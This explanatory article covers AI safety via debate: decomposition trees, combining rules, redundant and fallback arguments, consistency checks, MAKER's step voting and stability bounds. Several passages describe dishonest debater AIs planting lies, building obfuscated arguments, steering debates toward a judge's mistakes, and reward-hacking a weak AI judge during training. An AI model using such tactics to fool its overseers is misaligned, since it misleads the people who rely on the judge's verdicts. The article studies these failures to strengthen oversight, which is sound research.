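# Redundant decompositions and consistency checks within a single AI safety debate tree

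## Debate trees and how errors move up them

Debate, in AI safety, is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too technical for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who knows less than either of them, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using the verdicts as the training reward, so that over many debates the systems learn whatever wins, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy. "Multi-agent debate" usually refers to a different method, in which several copies of a model discuss a question and then vote, with no judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two.

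Most claims worth debating are too big to settle in one exchange, so the debater defending one breaks it into smaller claims, and breaks those down in turn, until a piece is small enough for the judge to decide. These claims form a tree with the original claim at the root. One wrong claim near the bottom can make the claim above it wrong, and the error can spread this way up to the root. The debater can guard against this by supporting a claim in several separate ways, so that it survives if one fails. Someone can also check the smaller claims against each other, since a contradiction means at least one of them is wrong. How much either method helps depends on the rules of the debate and on what caused the error.

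### From the root to a leaf

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information, so the game is zero-sum. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

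*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post on the theory of debate, gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The system has to search the literature, exclude flawed studies, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and pool them.

In a debate over the result, Alice, who defends the claim, might offer three subclaims: her search found the relevant studies, every study she kept meets the criteria, and she did the pooling correctly. Bob, the challenger, accepts the search and the pooling but disputes that every study meets the criteria. Alice splits that subclaim into one claim per study, and Bob disputes the one about study 12. Alice answers that study 12 assigned students at random, measured final exams and ran for eight weeks. Bob replies that it ran for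 four. The judge, who has never done a meta-analysis, checks the paper's methods section to see how long the study ran and names the winner.

The judge read almost none of the argument and accepted Bob's silence about the search and the pooling in place of checking them. The 2019 rules for human debaters in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, let the judge take any claim that both sides agree on as true. Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to the tree, arguing that a single path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about all the paths they did not take. This holds only if Bob would have chosen another path had it contained a worse problem.

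A *decomposition* is a set of subclaims that Alice says will settle the claim above them. Two subclaims under the same parent are *siblings*, and a subclaim small enough for the judge to decide directly is a *leaf*. *Width*, written q, is the number of subclaims under each claim, and *depth*, written d, is the number of levels from root to leaf. A full tree has q^d leaves, so a tree with ten subclaims under every claim and three levels has a thousand leaves, of which a debate reaches one after three rounds.

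### Combining rules

The effect of a false leaf on the root depends on the *combining rule*, the fixed function that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the parent. Theory papers call it an aggregator. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) require that correct answers to the subclaims always yield the correct answer to the parent, and they assume that all parties agree on the rule before the debate starts.

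The most common rule is "all", under which the parent is true if every subclaim is true. It fits any step-by-step argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that one can always split the claim that a long computation is correct into one claim about its first half and another about its second, then keep halving down to single steps. A million steps need only about 20 levels. But under "all", a single false subclaim makes its parent false, and if every level uses the same rule, it makes every claim above it false too. In the caffeine case, study 12 did not run for six weeks, so it does not meet the criteria. It is therefore false that every study kept meets them, and the meta-analysis is not what Alice said it was.

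Other rules forgive more. Under "any", one true subclaim carries the parent. Under a majority or a threshold the answer depends on the margin. Suppose the claim were instead that most of the 99 published papers on caffeine support the effect. If Alice says that 66 do, 17 of those 66 have to be wrong before the majority flips. If she says that 50 do, one is enough, and the majority rule has become as brittle as "all". (*Stability* is the name for a bound on how strongly small errors in the subclaims can change the parent.)

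If Study 12 falls short, the argument that caffeine works fails, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. The formal definition of a combining rule doesn't allow for this, because the rule must return the right answer for the parent. Strictly, then, the root has to be something like "a meta-analysis done to these criteria finds an effect". In informal debates, the subclaims together imply the answer, and a false subclaim only leaves the answer unsupported. A second decomposition is meant for cases like this, where a true conclusion rests on a broken argument.

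A good set of debate rules is complete and sound. *Completeness* means that if a claim is true, Alice can win by decomposing it honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that a false claim loses however Alice defends it, provided Bob plays honestly and well. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol has both properties, though soundness can fail with very small probability. Completeness doesn't guarantee that Alice wins if she is honest but makes a mistake.

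### Slips, lies and bad verdicts

Mistakes of that sort are *honest slips*, errors by a debater who is trying to be right, and long arguments often contain them. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and Alice gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 100 hold is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so about 63% of her arguments contain at least one wrong step. With 20 steps, the figure would be 18%. She would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step to get a 100-step argument entirely right nine times in ten. If slips clustered at the same error rate per step, as when a misread table spoils ten studies at once, fewer arguments would contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

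A *planted lie* is a false subclaim that Alice puts in on purpose. It needs a different calculation from an accidental slip because Alice chooses where it goes. A slip can occur at any step, including one that Bob understands well. When Alice plants a lie, she will look for a step where Bob is unlikely to find it or, as the factoring example below shows, for a way of arguing in which neither of them knows where it is.

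*Judge errors* are wrong verdicts at a leaf, and they can happen even when the debaters have done everything right. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. They also noted that Bob's case may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Each debate ends at one leaf, so a judge who is wrong about 5% of leaves gives the wrong verdict in about 5% of debates if the leaf is random. But the debaters' choices influence which leaf is reached. In a tree with 100 leaves, such a judge misjudges about five, and a dishonest Bob attacking a true claim needs to steer the debate to only one of them.

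Trained models learn to exploit weak judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports experiments in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using mathematics tasks with known answers and an AI model as the judge. When the researchers trained a single model on the judge's reward, the reward kept rising, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training by debate reduced the problem, but the researchers write that "hacking the judge is the default outcome from training with debate" without added measures to restrict the players. They also expect subjective questions to be harder for the judge than mathematics.

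*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a May 2025 outline by the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what else debate would need before it could give a trustworthy training signal. Two of the requirements match this division. A solution to obfuscated arguments concerns planted lies, and good human input concerns judge errors.

Each remedy affects the three kinds of error differently. A second decomposition can save Alice's argument if she makes a mistake in the first, but if she is lying, she can lie in both. *Consistency checks* test whether two statements in the same debate can both be true, without settling whether either is true. If Alice says in one part of her argument that study 12 enrolled 400 students and in another that it enrolled 140, the judge can tell that something is wrong without finding out which number is right. One variant, *cross-examination*,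 involves questioning a saved copy of a debater that does not know which branch the debate has taken.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In the caffeine debate, Bob had an easy job because he knew which subclaim was false. Barnes and colleagues give a toy case with the same feature. Alice, here the dishonest debater, claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When she divides the range, her counts have to add up to nine, so at least one must be wrong. She ends up defending the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. After one more division, she is claiming two primes above 5 and up to 10, and any judge can check that 7 is the only one.

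Irving and colleagues use the same method to count primes over ranges far too large to search. They use arguments of this kind to prove that a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to attack.

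Real debaters may know that a claim is false without knowing which of its subclaims is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes and far too big for known methods to factor. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, so Alice and Bob can both be certain that RSA-2048 has some. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. She picks a number X such that a factor is about as likely to lie below it as above it, and offers the subclaims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it.

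Bob knows that one of the subclaims is false, but he can't tell which unless he can factor the number. So he guesses, Alice splits that range again, and he guesses again. If one half is false at each split, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being on the false branch after ten splits. At the bottom of the tree, the judge checks a small range, finds no factor in it, and Alice wins.

This is an *obfuscated argument*, an argument for a false claim in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Such arguments are hard to outlaw because Alice can make the same complaint about Bob's case, which consists of a lemma and a proof that the lemma makes the test reliable. She can reply that one of those steps is surely wrong and that she cannot tell which. Every step the judge might check in Bob's argument is correct, but so is almost every step in Alice's. The judge could tell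 the arguments apart by checking enough steps, but a judge able to check that many would not need a debate, since the debaters could write out their arguments in full and give them to a checker.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat debate in practice. A proof about primality testing looks unlike a search for factors, and an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that someone would have found a flaw in the proof by now. They worry about the general recipe. A debater defending a claim that may be false picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the claim is true and about 50% likely if it is not, makes sure it sounds like something an honest debater would offer, argues that it implies the claim, and repeats. They also give a version in formal logic where every round doubles the number of leaves and exactly one leaf, equally likely to be any of them, is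 false. After seven rounds there are 128 leaves, and a judge who reads one at random finds it true more than 99% of the time, about as often as in an honest 100-step argument with a 1% chance of a slip at each step.

Recursive debate saves steps by expanding only the disputed part of an argument, but the saving disappears when neither debater can locate the error. Suppose an AI system can answer a question in 1,000 steps that only it can follow, and each of those expands into 1,000 steps that a person can follow. A full argument for a human judge takes a million steps, whereas a debate that expands only the disputed step needs about 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case in which Alice gets exactly one of the first 1,000 steps wrong and neither she nor Bob, the opposing debater, knows which. Bob then has to have all 1,000 expanded, which again takes a million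 steps.

### The physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI came to this problem by running debates between people. In the second half of 2019 they settled on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which are short and confusing and need little calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Two people who understood the question debated it before a judge who did not, with one assigned the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

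Free-text debates fell far short of that, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from weak points. So the team imposed a structure much like the tree above. In each round, each debater supported their position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, and then both raised objections to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the team let the dishonest debater choose which, to be on the safe side. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

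Crowd workers made poor judges, partly because they were inattentive. The team eventually admitted only people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

The structure dealt with evasion, but obfuscation then became a problem. An early case came up when Barnes was arguing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that without friction they must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she used Bernoulli's principle (faster flow goes with lower pressure) to argue for the dishonest side that one pipe would squirt farther, she could not identify the flawed step when arguing for the honest side.

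By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and that the resulting trees did not differ from honest ones in any way a judge could use. In their examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, a judge could not tell from the early branches which side contained the error, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without reading every node.

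Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest trees for comparison, and these were not reassuring. Each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The two sides hardly disagreed at the leaves, where the widest gap was between claims of roughly 100% and 96%. For the honest side to win there, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of anyone. In another honest tree, about three icebergs, they expected the honest debater to lose if a particular node came up for judgment.

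This evidence comes from a small team working on a handful of questions, and it consists of worked trees rather than win rates. The team had not systematically tested whether other physicists could find the hidden flaws. Still, the evidence shows that the problem occurs in ordinary language, without any cryptography, and later theoretical work has tried to solve it. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues avoid the problem for claims that have a sufficiently stable decomposition. The physics arguments seem unstable, since an error in any one of many nodes could invalidate the whole argument.

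### One path

Suppose Alice adds a second line of support for her claim about caffeine, such as a large survey linking students' coffee habits to their grades. She now has two *legs*. A leg is one of several complete decompositions offered for the same claim. Under the basic rules, Bob contests study 12, the judge reads that it ran for four weeks, and the debate ends without anyone looking at the survey.

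Irving and colleagues designed their debate game so that showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough, even if the opponent gave several, whereas competitive debating between people penalises a side that leaves points unanswered. This rule lets a single line of dispute stand for a large tree, but it also means that a second, redundant argument for the same claim gives the opponent more steps to attack. If each argument has 100 steps and a debater has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, at least one step is wrong in about 87% of cases with two arguments, against 63% with one, so the debater does better to give only one. For a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each, so that a weak piece is open to attack only if someone has overstated it.

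A debate that follows only one branch also cannot expose contradictions between branches. Alice may have given study 12 an enrolment of 400 in one branch and 140 in another, but the judge sees only one of these numbers. A second argument for a true claim protects it only if the rules let the claim stand when the first argument fails, and a contradiction between branches counts only if Bob may show both statements to the judge. Both rule changes have drawbacks. For example, if any one argument is enough to support a claim, Bob has to refute all of them to defeat a false claim.

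## Supporting one claim by several decompositions

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, Alice loses the debate if any of her arguments has a flaw, however many she gives. They suspected that judges would find this unintuitive. When an opponent shows that a debater's weaker point was misleading, a judge may be tempted to keep believing the same debater's emotionally convincing point, so judges may need explicit instructions to apply the rule.

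The rule suits deliberate lies better than honest mistakes. Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish exposed deception even when this leaves the original question unanswered, and a debater who supports a true claim with an argument she knows is false deserves that punishment. But if Alice makes an honest mistake in one argument, Bob can attack that argument, and her second argument doesn't protect her unless the rules let a claim survive the loss of one argument.

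### What counts as a second decomposition

A decomposition is *redundant* if the claim has another one and either would settle the claim alone. The test is to delete one decomposition and see whether the other still settles the claim. In addition to her meta-analysis, Alice might offer a single very large trial, run at twenty universities, with its own subclaims: the trial assigned students at random, few of them dropped out, and those given caffeine got better marks. If the meta-analysis fails because of study 12, the large trial still supports the claim that caffeine improves learning. The survey of coffee habits and grades counts as a redundant decomposition only if Alice maintains that it would settle the question alone. That would be hard to defend, because students who drink a lot of coffee differ from other students in many ways.

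Asking the same question several times guards against different errors than decomposing the claim in several ways. Alice could have three assistants read study 12 and report how long it ran. That protects her against a misreading, but all three are working on the same item in one list of subclaims, so they won't find out if her search missed half the literature.

Adding evidence to a decomposition does not create a second decomposition. Suppose Alice has no decisive trial, only a dozen weak signs that caffeine helps. She has one decomposition with a dozen subclaims, combined by something like a weighted sum. Removing any one sign weakens her case only slightly, and no single sign could support it alone. Finding a flaw in one subclaim reveals little about the strength of such a case, so Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to state how confident they are in each point. They also describe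 a debate in which one player summarises all the evidence, the other challenges any part of the summary, and the two narrow the dispute to a single consideration. They think this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about anything more complicated. For example, the evidence from three surveys of the same students cannot simply be added together, because the surveys overlap. People also find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before anyone relied on such debates.

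### All, any or majority

Rules that allow several legs must also specify how many have to hold. If each leg would settle the claim alone, one sound leg is logically enough, and a false claim has no sound leg. Extra legs would not threaten soundness if debates always caught false ones, but real debates miss some, so each extra leg gives a dishonest Alice another chance to get a false claim accepted.

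Take a claim with three legs of ten steps each. Suppose that an honest Alice gets each step wrong 2% of the time and that Bob finds every slip, so a leg fails 18.3% of the time (1 − 0.98^10). Suppose also that when the claim is false, a lying Alice gets any one leg past Bob and the judge 10% of the time. If the legs succeed or fail independently, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | True claim fails | False claim passes |
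|---|---|---|
| One leg only | 18.3% | 10% |
| Three legs, all must hold | 45.5% | 0.1% |
| Three legs, majority | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Three legs, any suffices | 0.6% | 27.1% |

The one-flaw rule is equivalent to "all must hold". It rejects nearly all of the liar's claims, but it also rejects almost half of the true claims that Alice defends honestly. "Any suffices" rejects few true claims but accepts many false ones. Majority does better than a single leg in both columns because an honest leg here is more likely than not to hold, a liar's leg is more likely than not to fail, and a majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

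With longer arguments, that same property hurts the honest debater. A leg of 100 steps, each wrong 1% of the time, fails 63% of the time, and three such legs under majority fail 70% of the time, so Alice would do better with one. Majority does little to stop a liar who can build obfuscated arguments. If 95% of her legs pass, majority accepts more than 99% of her false claims, and even requiring all three legs to pass accepts 86%. The table's figures also depend heavily on legs failing independently, and legs that one debater builds from one literature will often fail together.

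The rule also determines how much of the tree a debate has to visit. Under "all", Bob picks the leg he thinks is worst, and the debate goes down only that one. Under "any", Bob has to beat all three legs, but the players don't have to debate each one. Bob states his objection to each leg, and Alice picks the one she would most like to defend. Under majority, Bob names two legs that he says fail, and Alice defends one of them. Perfect players would get the same result this way as by debating every leg. Fallible players might not, because Alice may choose the leg that contains her mistake. Hearing Bob's objections first helps her choose, but it also helps a liar, who can pick the leg Bob has understood least.

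### Whole legs or single steps

Three legs take Alice about three times as much work as one. With the same work, she could instead keep one decomposition, check each of its ten steps three times, and go with the majority at each step. A step then goes wrong only if at least two of its three checks do, which happens about 0.12% of the time. The whole ten-step argument fails 1.2% of the time, compared with 8.8% for a majority vote over three whole legs.

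The gap arises because more pairs of errors do harm when whole legs are repeated than when each step is checked. With three legs, an error in one leg and an error in any other defeat the majority. There are three pairs of legs and 10 × 10 combinations of steps for each, which makes 300 harmful pairs. With checks on every step, two errors do harm only if they fall on the same step, which leaves 30 harmful pairs. If Alice instead makes three attempts at steps 1 to 5, takes the majority, and does the same for steps 6 to 10, the failure rate is in between, at 5.1%. The gap widens for longer arguments. The 100-step argument fails 63% of the time with one leg and 70% with three, but about 3% of the time when every step is triple-checked.

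This assumes that the errors are independent, that every step has the same error rate, that checking a step takes as much work as doing it, and that the three checks address the same question. Two people who reach a conclusion by different routes have no shared step 4 to compare, so step-level checking needs a fixed decomposition.

Checking the steps of a decomposition cannot fix a flaw in the decomposition itself. Suppose Alice's plan has a gap, such as a missing subclaim, 3% of the time. Triple-checking every step then leaves her with a failure rate of about 4%, and further checking cannot bring it below 3%. If she adds a second leg with a different plan, triple-checks the steps of both legs, and needs only one leg to succeed, the failure rate drops below 0.2%, provided that the two plans don't share a gap and that the loss of soundness is acceptable.

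Unlike extra decompositions, step-level checking also fits the existing rules of debate, because Alice can do all of it before she speaks. She then offers a single decomposition with fewer accidental errors, Bob attacks any subclaim he chooses, and one flaw is still enough to defeat her. The judge sees no more than before. Step-level checking does not prevent deliberate lies, since a debater who wants a false step in her argument will not vote it out.

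### Voting on a million steps

Step-level checking has worked on far more than ten steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used large language models (LLMs) to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and allowed no wrong moves. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position, which MAKER passed to the next call.

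For each move, MAKER kept sampling answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance of getting s steps right in a row is that number to the power s. With one error in 1,000 answers and no voting, a model has practically no chance of getting through a million steps. If the winner needs a lead of two votes, the chance is about 35%. A lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

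The expected cost of the whole task is approximately

c × s × k / (2p − 1),

where c is the price of one answer. At one error in 1,000 and a lead of three, that comes to about three answers per step. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total grows a little faster than the length of the task.

The formula also covers calls that each handle a block of m steps, in which case the cost is divided by a further factor, p^(m−1). The cost rises because two answers count as votes for the same thing only if they agree on the whole block, which rarely happens with long blocks. At one error per 1,000 steps and a target of 95% for overall success, blocks of 10,000 steps would cost roughly 15,000 times as much as single steps. Voting on complete solutions, the equivalent of comparing whole legs, would be far too expensive.

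Meyerson and colleagues set the lead at three, and MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. Voting settled nearly all the steps within the first few rounds. A few took notably longer, and the longest, step 10,241, needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the team printed for this step, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk. The prompt lists each peg from bottom to top, and the model had read the list backwards more than once.

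The team had looked for repeated errors of this kind beforehand. In two separate runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. In the full task, they counted the steps whose first two answers were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong around 10% of the time, against roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because a model's answers tend to get longer when its reasoning goes wrong. MAKER therefore discarded overlong and malformed answers and sampled again, which had little effect on the average error rate but reduced the number of steps with two wrong answers.

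The task suited voting. The prompt contained the strategy, so the models only had to follow it. Every step was the same type and had one correct answer in a fixed format, so MAKER could count votes by exact match. The team knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate in advance. A short program can solve the same puzzle. In the caffeine case, two correct summaries of a study would never match word for word, some steps would be much harder than others, and nobody would give Alice the decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from what they call insight, and warn that one step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

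They also ran a preliminary test of voting over decompositions, using multiplication of five-digit and six-digit numbers, which language models do badly. One group of agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the results. Other agents voted on the proposals, and the system recursively solved the two parts of the winning one. As the number of votes required increased, accuracy reached 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones. Because the system carries out only the winning decomposition, this takes much less computation than carrying out several in full. However, voting catches a bad decomposition only if the voters can recognise it by inspection, and some flaws appear only when an agent works through it.

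### Fallback legs

Alice can present her legs one at a time, holding back the second until Bob has refuted the first and the third until he has refuted the second. With ten-step legs that each fail 18.3% of the time, an honest Alice defending a true claim uses 1 + 0.183 + 0.033 legs on average, or about 1.2, compared with three if she presents them all at once. Her claim still fails only 0.6% of the time, as under "any suffices".

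The liar also keeps her advantage. If she passes each leg 10% of the time, three tries give her a 27% chance of passing at least one. She also takes up more of everyone's time, using 2.7 legs on average. Compared with running three legs in parallel, using the extra legs only as fallbacks saves about 1.8 legs on a true claim but only about 0.3 on a false one.

The number of failed legs is evidence about the claim. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. If the first leg holds, the probability that the claim is true rises to 89%. If the first fails and the second holds, it is 62%. If two fail and the third holds, it is only 25%, because a liar is three times as likely as an honest debater to produce that sequence. A rule that accepts the claim at this point accepts one the judge should doubt. Allowing only one fallback leg gives a better balance, since an honest debater then fails 3.3% of the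 time and a liar passes 19% of the time.

Irving and colleagues ruled out fallback arguments. In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice says, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who switches arguments admits defeat.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows how much a liar can gain by changing its answer. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so that it could change its target during the game, the honest program won only 74.4%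 and 59.7%. The comparison with fallback legs is loose, because this liar changed its answer, whereas a debater with a fallback leg defends the same answer in a new way.

A ban on switching also gives an honest debater an incentive to defend her own mistakes, because she loses if she admits one. Irving and colleagues considered a variant that removes this incentive by treating each statement as the work of a separate agent with its own score. The judge would then have to rate individual statements in the middle of a debate. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can easily see who won but can hardly say which moves were mistakes.

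*Recursion payments* are another way to restrain the liar. A debater must pay to take a disputed claim down another level, which discourages circular arguments that would otherwise go on for as long as the rules allowed. Suppose Bob disputes a claim that Alice has made. If the claim is honest and rests on a finite argument, Alice pays to continue, reaches a leaf that the judge can check, and wins. If it rests on a circular argument, she would have to keep paying without ever reaching such a leaf. Bob then states his alternative answer and pays nothing, and the judge trusts neither answer because neither side will pay to develop its own.

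The same penalty can be applied to fallback legs. Let the difference between winning and losing be one unit. After losing her first leg, a debater gains by trying another only if her chance of success with it is greater than the penalty. An honest Alice with a true claim has an 82% chance of success per leg, and the liar has 10%, so with a penalty of 0.3 Alice gains by trying another leg and the liar does not. The penalty reduces Alice's payoff by about 0.065 units per debate on average.

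How well this works depends on the gap between the two chances. If the legs have 100 steps, Alice's chance is 37%, and with a charge of 0.3 she has little reason to continue unless she has triple-checked her steps. A liar whose obfuscated argument passes 95% of the time will readily accept the charge.

### Whether answering objections uses up the debate

Each fallback leg also uses rounds that the debaters could have spent going deeper. With ten subclaims under every claim, a debate of 12 rounds can cover a tree with a trillion leaves. If three legs share those 12 rounds, each leg gets four rounds and can cover only 10,000 leaves. Tripling the debate's length restores the lost depth.

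The alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a broader argument of this sort in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a post on what debate can achieve without assuming that people can answer hard questions by breaking them down. In the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues, each round adds computing power, on the assumption that the judge makes no mistakes with the information available. Demski instead considers a judge whom a debater can fool. In his example, an AI system proposes routes for a travelling salesman, who needs a short path through a list of cities. The judge could easily check a route's length, but approves any route that the system describes with words like "democratic" or "peaceful", without looking at the distances. The judge can correct this mistake once somebody explains it.

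With such a judge, the opening answer may be dishonest, and Bob's objection only brings the judge to where a reliable judge would already have been. The objection may also be dishonest, so the next round has to guard against that, and so on. Because all the later rounds are used to keep the judge from being misled about the first, this kind of debate can solve only problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. PSPACE is believed to be much larger. In the comments, Demski wrote that the "pspace capabilities of debate are eaten up by error correction."

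Demski also worried that a losing debater would never stop arguing. In a zero-sum game, a debater who has run out of honest arguments does better to try a dishonest one than to concede, because conceding certainly loses the debate and having the last word might win it. He proposed scoring each statement separately, so that a player gains one point for an apparently decisive objection and the player whose argument it defeats loses two. Under this scheme, a dishonest reply is worth making only if the opponent has less than a 50% chance of refuting it. With a one-point penalty, a dishonest reply would nearly always be worth trying, because the debate might end before the refutation came. Like recursion payments, the penalty discourages debaters from prolonging a lost argument.

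Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the penalty also discourages honest players from objecting. Alice can open with a lie, and Bob may concede rather than risk two points on an objection that she could answer with another lie. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. Shah also argued that no scoring rule could help in the worst case, where every argument, honest or not, has a convincing counterargument, because nothing in the game would then distinguish honesty from dishonesty. At least some honest arguments must have no convincing counterargument. Demski did not want to assume even that, and instead hoped that convincing replies to honest arguments are merely harder to find during training. He added that spelling this out had somewhat lowered his confidence in debate, and he conceded that his scoring rule needs odd assumptions, under which debate looks doomed anyway.

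Shah did not accept that the power was lost, because the judge does not have to check every branch. The debaters only need to be able to find a checkable tree. He first thought he could derive the existence of such trees from Demski's premise that every bad argument has an explanation of what is wrong with it. Demski replied by asking what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, then "fish" is the correct answer, but no tree of arguments could establish it. Shah answered that the honest reply is that nobody can know, but he eventually gave up the derivation. He also agreed that the PSPACE result proves nothing about the safety of debate on messy questions. Demski's objection to applying the result to a judge who can be fooled therefore stands, although the exchange did not show how much power such a debate would lose.

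Another commenter argued that if the judge cannot trust the lower claims in a tree, and a fair share of those claims are dishonest, most trees will contain at least one dishonest claim and most debates will end in a useless answer. For a question whose full explanation is exponentially long, the commenter expected people to need exponentially many debates to get one good answer. Demski replied that his claim covered only the NP-like cases, where the explanation is short. For harder questions, he suggested freezing a trained generation of debaters and letting the judge consult them while training the next.

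One of Demski's examples shows how a debater can use a second decomposition to avoid rebutting the first. Player 1 says that 2 + 2 is 4 and gives a short, checkable argument. Player 2 says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Player 1 asks which step of the short argument is wrong, Player 2 cannot say. Player 2 suggests that the error lies somewhere deep in Player 1's tree and invites everyone to examine Player 2's tree instead, which endlessly breaks each sum into more sums of the same kind. Shah preferred rules that make each side examine the other's argument in depth, and he noted that a debate could explore both arguments in parallel with twice the resources. With recursion payments, Player 2 would have to make a payment at every level of the endless tree, while Player 1 would make only a few before reaching a sum that the judge can do.

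## Stability: how redundancy changes the chance of catching a false claim

Bob can attack a false claim without knowing where the flaw is by picking one of Alice's subclaims at random. His chance of success depends on what share of her subclaims are false. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of the 99 papers on caffeine support the effect. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those subclaims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least about 26% of the time. If she says that 50 do, only one may be false, and a random pick would find it 2% of the time.

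A claim that 66 papers support a conclusion has 16 to spare if only 50 are needed. This redundancy forces a dishonest debater to lie more often, which makes her easier to catch.

### How errors pass from the subclaims to the parent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by asking how much damage errors in the subclaims can do. Start from the true answers to all the subclaims and let an adversary corrupt them at random, under one restriction: no subclaim may be wrong with probability greater than ε. The adversary can coordinate the errors in any way. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every such arrangement of errors,

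probability that the parent comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ means that small errors lower in the tree can cause only small errors higher up. For the 66 papers, the adversary's best plan is to corrupt a random 17 of them at once. Each paper is then wrong 26% of the time, and the majority is wrong every time, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If ε is 1%, the adversary can do this in 3.9% of cases and must leave the answers alone in the rest.

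Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through the same example with a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. To overturn the majority, an adversary must corrupt a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so they get ρ = 4. The figure for 99 papers is slightly lower because the adversary must corrupt a whole number of papers.

This definition comes from the July 2026 correction of the paper. The 2025 version used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely a subclaim is to be wrong given the answers to the others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, which describe how often each subclaim is wrong overall.

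Suppose each of the 66 papers has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. If that limit holds whatever the other answers are, errors cannot cluster much, and the chance that 17 or more papers are wrong is about 1 in 5,000. If the limit applies only to each paper's overall error rate, a dishonest debater can leave every paper correct 61% of the time and corrupt 17 at once the other 39%, so a guarantee has to allow for that case.

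### Computing ρ

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals the *fractional block sensitivity* of the combining rule at the true answers. The term comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read to work out an answer.

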